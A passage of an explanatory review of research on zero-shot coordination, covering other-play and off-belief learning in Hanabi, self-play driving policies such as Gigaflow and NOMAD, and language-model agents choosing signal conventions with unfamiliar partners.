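Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, and the random numbers used in training determine which one. Suppose one company's agents learn to pull lever 3 and another's learn to pull lever 7. Each company's agents get a perfect score of 1 in its own tests, but score 0 when paired with the other company's agents. If many companies trained agents this way, agents from two different companies would match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

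Two agents that both pulled the tenth lever would earn 0.9. This lever is a focal point because its payoff is unique, so two designers could each identify it even if they had numbered the levers differently. But an agent that pulls it earns nothing with a partner that always pulls lever 3.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule separate designers should adopt if they can't agree on their agents' actions beforehand. They gave the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. Their proposal, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping levers 3 and 7 is a symmetry because both give a reward of 1, but swapping lever 3 with the tenth lever is not.

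Self-play looks for the strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂ with the highest average score *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-play instead maximizes

the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over all symmetries *φ*

where *φ*(*π*₂) is the second player's strategy after the relabelling *φ*. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game, so the two can't build a habit around a label.

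If both players plan to pull lever 3, randomly reordering the nine equal levers makes the partner's lever equally likely to be any of the nine, so the average score is 1/9. The tenth lever is never reordered, so it scores 0.9. If both players pull the tenth lever with probability *q* and one of the others the rest of the time, the average score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest at *q* = 1. Under other-play, the tenth lever would be the best choice even if it paid only 0.12, because guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average.

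Once every designer uses other-play, none gains by being the only one to switch to another rule. An agent that went back to lever 3, for example, would never pick the same lever as its partner.

Other-play can settle who goes first only if the game contains a difference it can use. On the one-lane street, the two cars are in the same position, so swapping them is also a symmetry. A version of other-play that includes such swaps has to give both cars the same strategy. The shared strategy with the highest average payoff is to go 10% of the time. It earns 0.25 points per car, barely more than the 0.24 of the mixed equilibrium and a tenth of what a tie-break rule would earn.

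### Hints in a card game

The standard test for such methods is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and the third wrong play ends the game. A player can use a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings that the rules do not specify, such as "play this card now".

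Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed. The self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read this as "play your second card".

Other-play, which shuffled the five colours, raised the score between strangers to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. The score between strangers rose to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which cards were playable. With the prediction task but without other-play, it was 17.65, so the task accounts for part of the improvement.

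Shuffling the colours can't remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged.

Other-play also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include the points scored in games where the players ran out of lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Twenty games per agent is a small sample, but both agents played the same 20 decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of them and worse on three.

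The same gap between self-play and cross-play can appear in driving policies and in language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) also tests language models on versions of Hanabi.

### Removing private signals

Off-belief learning addresses private signals more directly, by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns 0.5 if he declines to guess.

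Under self-play, some teams learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog. Each team scores 10 when its own members play together. Agents from different teams score 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of zero.

An agent trained by off-belief learning assumes that all past actions came from a partner choosing at random, but that everyone will play well from now on. When Bob sees the light on, the probability of a cat is

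*P*(on | cat) ÷ [*P*(on | cat) + *P*(on | dog)]

A random Alice turns the light on equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob still gives each animal a probability of one half after seeing the light. Guessing would score zero on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice is trained to expect this. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Separately trained agents all learn to do this, so they also score 5 when paired with strangers.

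The agent assumes that only its partner's past moves are random, and this limit changes what Alice does. In ordinary k-level reasoning, a first-level agent expects its partner's future moves to be random too. Alice would then have no reason to pay to remove the barrier, since Bob might guess wrong even with the animal in front of him, so she would end the game for 1 point.

Designers can repeat the procedure. A second-level agent interprets past actions as if a first-level agent had chosen them, a third-level agent as if a second-level agent had, and so on. In Hanabi, a first-level agent takes the hint "green" to mean only that the card is green. A second-level agent can also infer that its partner probably had a useful reason for the hint. Repeating the procedure restores these extra meanings in an order that every designer can reproduce.

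The last column of the table is for games with a bot trained to imitate human players.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had different network designs from the others, so their row is not strictly comparable. Level 1 shows that a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 points with almost no conventions. Scores with the human-like bot are much lower because people use conventions that none of these agents learned. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) has since introduced a common test of this kind, with bots based on more than 100,000 human games.

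Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning leads every designer to the same strategy, but only in games where players take turns. If both players move once and simultaneously, they have no past actions to interpret, and the method is identical to self-play. In the lever game, it would pull one of the nine equal levers. They point out that a designer can impose an order on simultaneous moves, but that the order may change the result. On the one-lane street, two carmakers would then have to agree on which car counts as first, which is the problem they started with.

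### One changed setting

The best recent Hanabi scores between strangers came from a standard algorithm with a larger bonus for keeping choices random during training (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). Because its partner keeps trying different actions, an agent can't depend on the partner's exact habits. After training, each agent takes the action its policy gives the highest probability.

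In two-player games with a bonus of 0.01, agents scored 24.51 when paired with themselves and 15.45 with strangers. With a bonus of 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. The previous best score with strangers was 24.30. In five-player games, the score with strangers rose from 0.3 to 21.3 when the bonus went from 0.01 to 0.08.

Forkel and colleagues proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealized form of this training always reaches the same strategy. They withdrew an earlier claim that covered the noisy steps of real training after finding a mistake in the proof. The shared strategy can also be a poor one. In the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier still earns 2 points after an 8-point penalty, but the agents learn to end the game for 1 point because a partner acting so randomly might not use the information.

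The method would fail on the lever game too. When both players pull levers almost at random, whichever lever one player picks, the other matches it about one time in ten. A lever worth 1 point then averages 0.10 and the tenth lever averages 0.09, so agents learn to pick one of the nine equal levers, and strangers again average 0.11. A high Hanabi score is therefore weak evidence that a method can break a tie on a street.

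### Joining a group that already has a convention

All these methods assume that the partner's designer was also preparing for strangers, but in ad hoc teamwork the partner can be anyone. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without a strategy agreed beforehand. Researchers usually judge such an agent by how well a team performs on average after the agent replaces one of its members.

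The best choice depends on the partners. In the lever game, suppose a share *x* of strangers pull the tenth lever and the rest are self-play agents spread evenly over the other nine. Pulling the tenth lever earns 0.9*x* on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − *x*)/9. The two are equal when *x* is about 11%. Below that, an agent does better by pulling one of the nine, although it will usually fail to match its partner either way.

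An agent can do much better if it watches the group first. After seeing two members pull lever 3 once, it knows to pull lever 3 too. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents both to score well with copies of themselves (self-play) and to match a small number of observed choices by the group. They tested this in simulations of traffic, communication and team coordination. Self-play teaches the agent how to act in situations it never observed. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, explain that the observations enlarge the "basin of attraction" of the group's convention, which is the range of starting points from which self-play will arrive at that convention.

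This suits robotaxis entering a city full of human drivers, whose shared habits they can observe. It is less useful when two companies' cars arrive at the same time and neither fleet has a settled way of treating the other.

A group can also form its convention while its members are learning. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster and colleagues (2020) simulated groups whose members preferred different outcomes but could reach many of the game's states only by acting together. The agents established conventions and switched between them, and sometimes worked against their own preferred outcome to keep the group coordinated. They learned from rewards alone, without planning or reasoning about one another. This supports the looser definition of a convention for machines, since these agents formed conventions without the common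 knowledge that Lewis required.

### Partners that can also adapt

Agents that adapt to their partners can deadlock when paired with each other. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, found this in Task-Relay, a simulated manufacturing task in which two agents build an object by one of five routes. When all routes gave the same reward, agents trained with a five-level form of k-level reasoning scored 88% of the maximum with partners that stuck to one route, but 9% with partners that could adapt to several. In the second case, each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose.

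In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) had obtained competitive Hanabi scores with this training method by training all the levels at once, without giving the agents a list of symmetries.

Sriraman and colleagues define conventions by how well strategies work together. In the April 2026 version of their paper, two strategies belong to the same convention if their joint score is at most a small amount, *ε*, below the lower of their self-play scores. Strategies from different conventions must score at least a larger amount, *δ*, below it. In the lever game, each lever is a convention. Agents lose nothing when they pull the same lever and at least 0.9 when they pull different ones. The October version drops the two margins and lets conventions overlap, because an adaptive agent can follow more than one. Unlike Lewis's definition, both versions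 leave out what the agents expect of each other, so a researcher can apply them using test scores alone.

The method, ConventionPlay, has three stages:

1. Self-play produces a varied set of agents that each follow one convention. The researchers test every pairing and group the agents into conventions according to their scores.
2. Each agent in a second set trains with partners from several conventions, but never all of them. It learns to follow whichever of those conventions its partner uses.
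3. The final agent trains with both sets. It learns to try a high-paying convention first, see whether the partner follows, and give way if it doesn't.

The researchers compared ConventionPlay with earlier methods in Task-Relay and two other games. In one, the players try to choose the same action out of eight, twenty times in a row. In the other, they try to meet at one of six landmarks. The table covers the versions in which each convention earns a different reward. Scores are percentages of each game's maximum, which even a perfect agent couldn't reach because many partners can't follow the best convention.

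| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best earlier method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay has a clear advantage with adaptive partners, and a large one in Task-Relay. Trying out conventions also has drawbacks when the partner is fixed. In the action-matching game, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds testing a partner that would never change, whereas most of the other methods matched the partner within three. When all the Task-Relay routes gave the same reward, ConventionPlay scored 83% with fixed partners, compared with 90% for the best earlier method.

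Wasting a few rounds out of twenty does little harm in a game, but a car on a street has to test whether another will yield gently, for instance by creeping forward where it can still stop. The test partners also either stuck to one convention or followed the other player's lead, so the results don't show what happens when two ConventionPlay agents meet and both try to lead, as they would if every company adopted the method.

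### Agreeing on the learning rule

The main objection to other-play is that choosing a learning rule is also a coordination problem. Designers who use other-play don't need to agree on which lever their agents will pull, but they still need to agree to use it.

In the 2021 study, Hu and colleagues had level-4 agents from off-belief learning play Hanabi with an agent trained by other-play. Both kinds scored more than 21 points with separately trained agents of their own kind, but only 14.46 with each other. Two companies could therefore each use a respected method for training agents to play with strangers, and their agents could still score about a third lower when paired.

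One reply is that a learning rule requires much less agreement, because designers would choose it once and it would cover games that nobody had thought of yet. Hu and colleagues also argued in 2020 that other-play is not an arbitrary choice. They reasoned that if labels are unavailable, no other rule yields a higher reward when everyone uses it, so careful designers could arrive at it separately.

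*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows a gap in this argument. It defines a label-free coordination game, in which each designer trains a team on a randomly relabelled copy of the same problem. The teams then each send one agent to play the original problem together. Other-play can fail here because it sometimes has more than one best answer.

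In one example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 point in a round if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's choice after the first round. They have to guess in the first round, which averages zero points. If they match, they can be sure of matching again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Both plans average 0.5 points over the two rounds, and other-play rates them equally. But if one designer's agent repeats and the other's switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and the average is −0.5.

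Treutlein and colleagues fixed other-play by adding a tie-break rule. Each designer trains up to 32 strategies, scores them with the same function, a neural network with fixed random weights, and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that an exact version of this method is optimal for the label-free problem. They were still dissatisfied because the designers have to agree in advance on an arbitrary function, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid that kind of agreement. This may be acceptable in practice because, as they noted, a central authority could recommend one function for many different problems, much as aviation uses aircraft addresses for every encounter.

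They proposed a stricter test, in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random numbers. "Repeat what worked" might count as a high-level idea because it is simple, but Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. In another of their games, every best strategy under other-play depends on an arbitrary choice of which player should switch.

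Technical differences may matter little between agents trained with the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of the training method other-play, which differed in network design, training schedule and other technical choices, and tested them on the cooperative game Yokai. Eleven versions learned too poorly to use. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with separately trained agents of the same version and 4.85 with agents of other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for companies that agree on a method but write their own code. However, one team wrote all the versions, and it tested only one method and one game.

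The designers also have to agree on what counts as a symmetry. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written list with relabellings that a program learns, keeping those that turn one well-coordinated team into another equally good one. Agents trained this way coordinated better with strangers than agents trained with the game's exact symmetries. The designers still have to choose this broader kind of symmetry over others. Muglich and colleagues write that other-play with no relabellings is just self-play, while other-play with every conceivable relabelling prepares the agent for a partner that acts at random.

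For cars, the choice of symmetries would decide which traffic rules an agent can learn. In a simulator without traffic law, left and right are interchangeable, and so are "arrived first" and "arrived second". Other-play would shuffle these labels, so a car couldn't use them to break a tie, although human drivers use both left and right and arrival order at four-way stops. A carmaker would have to exclude those labels from the shuffling, and a rival that excluded different ones would again be training for a different game.

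## Driving policies trained only with copies of themselves

A driving simulator poses the same problem as the ten levers, but a road offers more ways to break a tie, such as lanes, lights, stop lines and arrival times. A driving policy is the neural network that turns what a car observes into steering and acceleration.

Several research groups have tested which road rules appear when every simulated car runs the same policy and learns without human examples. The cars learn to take turns, but not always in the order that traffic law requires.

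### Early road rules in simulation

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained small groups of cars with a simple reward. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. If two cars collided, both lost a point, whichever had caused the crash. Seven familiar rules emerged, including stopping at signals and keeping to lanes.

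The cars sensed each light as one of three numbers with no preset meaning, so two training runs could settle on opposite meanings, much as Quine remarked that red could have meant "go". The researchers had to watch each trained policy drive to work out which number it treated as red.

The rules also depended on how much traffic there was and how well the cars could sense it. A car alone at a junction had no need to obey the light. Cars obeyed signals more often in heavier traffic, or when the simulator randomly deleted some of their laser-sensor readings. They also kept to lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% of the readings missing, although at 75% they learned poorly. A car that senses the others clearly can find its own way around them, so it gains less from a rule that makes them predictable.

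### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger experiment at Apple. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one small policy controlled every road user. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run.

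A car earned 1 point for each waypoint it reached. A collision cost it

*α* + 0.1*v*

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *α* is a weight between 0 and 3 that the simulator drew at random for each car. At 10 m/s, a collision cost the most careful cars 4 points but the least careful only 1, no more than they could earn at the next waypoint. Other terms penalized leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, reversing and harsh acceleration, or rewarded driving straight along the middle of a lane. Most of these also had random weights.

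Each car could observe its own weights but not those of other cars, so a cautious car that met one running red lights or driving against traffic could recognize it only by its movements. In the simulator, up to 5% of cars were also occasionally blind to other vehicles, up to 10% braked hard for no reason, and all traffic lights were off in a fifth of the episodes.

The detailed list of rewards includes none for yielding to another car. The cars still learned to take turns merging, to get through junctions without lights and to clear occasional gridlocks, presumably because a blocked car earns no reward for reaching waypoints. In one test, an obstruction squeezed several motorway lanes into one. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the farthest lane only sometimes merged, but after 90 million every car got through.

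The designers supplied other rules, such as which way to drive, which they set through the lane reward. The simulator also mirrored some of its maps, turning right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the cars had to use the map to determine the correct side instead of learning to always drive on one side. This resembles other-play's shuffling of labels, except that all the cars in a world had the same mirrored map.

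The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on the CARLA driving simulator. On the other two, which use scenes from recorded drives, it scored 93.8 against 92.2 (nuPlan) and 99.2 against 94.3 (Waymax). Most of the other vehicles in these tests followed fairly simple programs, such as a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The scores are good evidence that the policy can avoid such vehicles, but weaker evidence that it would agree with another advanced policy about who goes first.

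In another test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy with the same cautious settings, whereas human drivers share the road with strangers. The 3 million kilometres are a self-play result, like the Hanabi agents' high scores with copies of themselves.

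The policy also scored 0.62 on a standard measure of similarity to recorded human driving, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings themselves, so it drove less like people than the label "naturalistic" might suggest. The work was done entirely in simulation, with little attempt to model cameras and other sensors.

### Staged meetings in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They hope to eventually drive a real car in their city. They trained on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 metres square. Their rewards were similar to Gigaflow's. They set no penalty for crossing a stop line, because most stop lines in Tartu only require drivers to give way.

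The researchers then staged 63 meetings at junctions and roundabouts. In each, one car was on the main road and the other was behind a stop line on a side road. They would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the meetings even though it had priority. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the cars and repeated all 63 meetings. Only one result changed. A car behind a stop line had gone first when it could detect the line but waited when it couldn't, which is the opposite of what the law would suggest.

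The cars had a workable convention, but it was not the traffic code. Something else, perhaps their speeds or the angle of the roads, seems to have settled the order, but the study does not identify it. The cars had probably not learned the code in reverse, because 59% is 37 meetings out of 63, which is close enough to half for chance to explain the difference. They also don't seem to have decided at random, because independent random choices at these odds would have changed about 30 results on the second run, and only one changed.

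A car with this convention would often clash with one that obeys the stop line. Suppose a Tartu car meets a law-abiding car from another company, is equally likely to be on either road, and behaves as it would with a copy of itself. On the main road, it yields 59% of the time, and then both cars wait. On the side road, it goes 59% of the time, and then both cars go. Their actions are compatible in only 41% of meetings. Using the points from the one-lane street, the average score is −4.9 per car, even worse than in the clash between "northbound first" and "smaller first". Real cars would watch each other and brake, so many of these crashes would turn into hesitation.

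Pal and colleagues' results suggest one reason the stop lines didn't matter. The Tartu cars had exact positions and speeds for the vehicles around them, so they could settle who went first by watching each other. Sisask and colleagues want to add hidden vehicles and sensor errors to the training because real cars face both. These additions might also give the cars a reason to use the lines.

A larger policy might behave differently too. The Tartu policies had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's networks, and scored far lower on CARLA. Gigaflow rarely ran stop signs there, but it's unclear whether this was due to its scale or to a direct penalty. The Gigaflow paper's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but its appendix describes one only for red lights.

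### Meetings with scripted cars and pedestrians

In CARLA tests, the Tartu policy drove among scripted cars instead of copies of itself. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was coming the other way. Both cars braked before they touched, but then neither cleared the road, as in the nose-to-nose standoffs between robotaxis. The policy got stuck in 17% of CARLA scenarios, though that figure also includes cases where it stopped in the middle of a tight turn. In training, the oncoming car had usually been a copy that could also move aside. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

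The researchers also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy therefore mostly treated a stop sign as a place to avoid a collision rather than as an instruction to stop. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

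Cars were also inconsistent with pedestrians. In 64 scenes with a person waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39%. When the person was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the person in 15% and passed behind in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which brings the total for yielding to 85%. The simulated pedestrians always walked along fixed paths, so a car could safely aim for the space behind them. A real person who saw a car approaching might stop or step back, blocking that space.

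Even a direct penalty did not guarantee that the policy learned the intended rule. Training penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line in the oncoming lane.

In the training records, 49% of collisions involved at least one car that lost almost nothing by crashing (a collision weight below 0.1). If the random weights were independent, about 19% of vehicle pairs would have included such a car. When one car's weight was this low, the other car's caution made little difference to whether they collided.

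### Separately trained policies that fit together

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, paired policies from separate training runs and found almost no loss in performance. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a policy from one city to another. For example, a policy first learns to imitate recorded human driving in Boston, then practises with copies of itself on a map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. During practice, it earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road.

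NOMAD also penalizes the policy for drifting away from the human-like one it started from. In each situation, the penalty is proportional to

the sum over all actions *a* of *h*(*a*) × ln[*h*(*a*) ÷ *π*(*a*)]

where *h*(*a*) is the probability that the imitation policy would choose the action and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the new policy would. If both policies choose alike, the sum is zero. Suppose the imitation policy would yield at a certain gap 80% of the time and go 20%. A new policy that does each half the time gets a sum of 0.19, while one that goes 99% of the time gets 3.2. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where this earns enough to outweigh the penalty.

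In self-play, the adaptation raised the share of cars that reached their goals in Singapore from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on when the researchers stopped training. It also made the policy drive more like people in Singapore, although it had no examples from there.

For the cross-play test, Wang and colleagues ran the training five times with different random seeds and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting policies, five in self-play and 20 in cross-play. The table gives the stage of training with the highest self-play success for each pair of cities.

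| Transfer | Success with copies | Success with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% |

The researchers compared 48 stages of training, and the two averages never differed by more than half a percentage point. Unlike the collapse in Hanabi, this result shows that self-play does not have to leave each training run with its own convention.

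But success here depends heavily on what a car does alone, such as staying on the road and arriving within nine seconds. In the Boston-to-Singapore test, only 0.7% of cars failed after a collision. If driving among strangers had raised that share by a third, the success rate would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The test is better at detecting standoffs, because a car that waits too long fails.

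The five runs also had far more in common than five companies' systems would. They shared a simulator, a map, a reward and a network design, and all stayed close to imitating the same human driving. Only the random numbers differed. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shared human-like starting point. A Waymo and a Zoox differ in sensors, maps, training data and rewards, and any of these differences could lead them to different conventions. In Hanabi, mixing two good training methods was enough to lower the score. A stronger test for driving would vary the training setup as well as the random numbers, as Wolski and colleagues did in the card game Yokai.

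NOMAD's policies succeeded less often in traffic that followed recorded human routes. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lost convention, since a car may merge expecting the other to make room. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable because recorded cars can't react. Still, five policies can agree with one another and share a habit that doesn't work with people.

### Harder training partners

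Another way to prepare a driving policy for unfamiliar cars is to train it with more difficult partners. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewarded half the cars for making their neighbours' software less certain about what to do, while the other half learned to drive normally among them. On recorded traffic from the nuPlan dataset, the resulting policy scored 99.1%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary self-play.

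The gain came mainly from reaching more goals. The collision rate barely changed, at 9.5% compared with 9.6%, and on two other datasets it was slightly higher than with ordinary self-play. The researchers did not test the policy with separately trained policies, and they acknowledge that it does not necessarily respect right of way, because the reward does not include it. The method may make a car more robust, but there is little sign yet that it helps separately trained cars agree on who goes first.

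### Adding a little human driving

Human examples can supply the missing convention more directly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples a policy needs. They trained an imitation policy on a small sample of human driving from a Waymo dataset. They then trained a new policy from scratch through self-play, using the same kind of penalty as NOMAD to keep it close to the imitation policy. The new policy practised for the equivalent of about 63 years in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

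The researchers tested each policy with copies of itself and among vehicles that followed recorded human routes. An at-fault collision is one that the policy caused.

| Human driving used | Collisions with copies | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Left the road in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
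| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Using half an hour of human driving data in training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. But the policies trained with human data left the road more often than the one trained without it.

Policies with the anchor also left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. They took 6.4 seconds on average to reach a goal. Policies without it took 3.8 seconds and tended to rush because the training method values early rewards more. Crashes were also milder with the anchor, with 2.0% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it. Similarity to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more.

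Imitation alone worked less well. A model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of the recorded scenes and collided in 6.1% when it drove among copies of itself. In another comparison, policies trained only against recorded traffic had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3% in that traffic and 0.8 to 1.2% among their own copies. Self-play seems to teach a car to deal with others that react, while human data seems to teach it the habits that people expect.

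The absolute figures depend on how difficult the scenes are. In the 200 hardest, the at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, although some of the collisions were probably unavoidable because a recorded vehicle cut in abruptly. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

Other researchers have used more human data. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards cars for driving the way a large model of human driving predicts. *TerraZero* (2026), which reviews these methods, objects that an earlier method tied its policy to recorded behaviour and kept self-play from exploring beyond it. That objection is fair if the aim is the best possible driver, but a better convention for deciding who goes first only helps once the other car uses it too.

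If Waymo and Zoox each anchor their policies to human driving in the same city, both may also learn the same local conventions for who goes first, without communicating or agreeing on a rule. This is a reasonable guess, but neither NOMAD nor the study by Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies anchored to different data. It would also work only for encounters that appear in the data. Thirty minutes of data is only 200 nine-second clips, and perhaps none of them shows two drivers meeting on a narrow street where one has to reverse.

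## Language-model agents from different developers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text that includes traffic codes and many accounts of people making way for one another. Rival companies train on much of the same material, so their models might share enough conventions to coordinate at a first meeting. They often succeed when they need to choose the same thing, but have more trouble when one has to go and the other has to wait.

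### Two countries' driving rules

Further training on different conventions can make models fail to coordinate. In an experiment published in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to both. The two trained copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

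The researchers built this clash into the training, so the experiment shows only that the models did not resolve it when they met. Two real cars on the same road would normally follow the same country's rule. GPT-3.5 was also already an old model at the time. The experiment does not show whether models clash when nobody has trained them to disagree.

### A signal with two meanings

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with the cat-and-dog game used to explain off-belief learning. Alice can remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points. She can instead signal with the light, which carries no penalty but is ambiguous, and Bob's guess then wins or loses the pair 10 points.

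If strangers each pick their own meaning for the light, they score zero points on average. If Alice thinks Bob will interpret her signal correctly with probability *q*, the expected score from using it is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This is higher than the guaranteed 5 points only if *q* is above 0.75.

The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog, without considering the option of declining to guess.

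Other agents sent signals that carried no information. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light regardless of which animal they saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. When told this, it always switched on the light, although the copy could learn nothing from that.

Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs to play the game. Each program contained instructions for both Alice and Bob, so the researchers could pair one program's Alice with another's Bob. The last column is for models that received a short set of written principles, described below.

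| Program's partner | Average score | With written principles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own other half | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Another program by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| A program by a different model | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Programs written by different models scored close to zero, the score expected from arbitrary signals. Many tried to match animals to light settings by alphabetical order or some other sequence, but they disagreed about the sequence. Some put "on" first, while others put "off" first, treating it as 0 and "on" as 1. The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since dog comes after cat in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

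### Getting through a narrow tunnel

The study's appendix describes a task much more like the one-lane street. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap ends. The middle tile has room for only one agent. They move simultaneously, and if both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. Each turn subtracts a point, and a perfect crossing scores −5.

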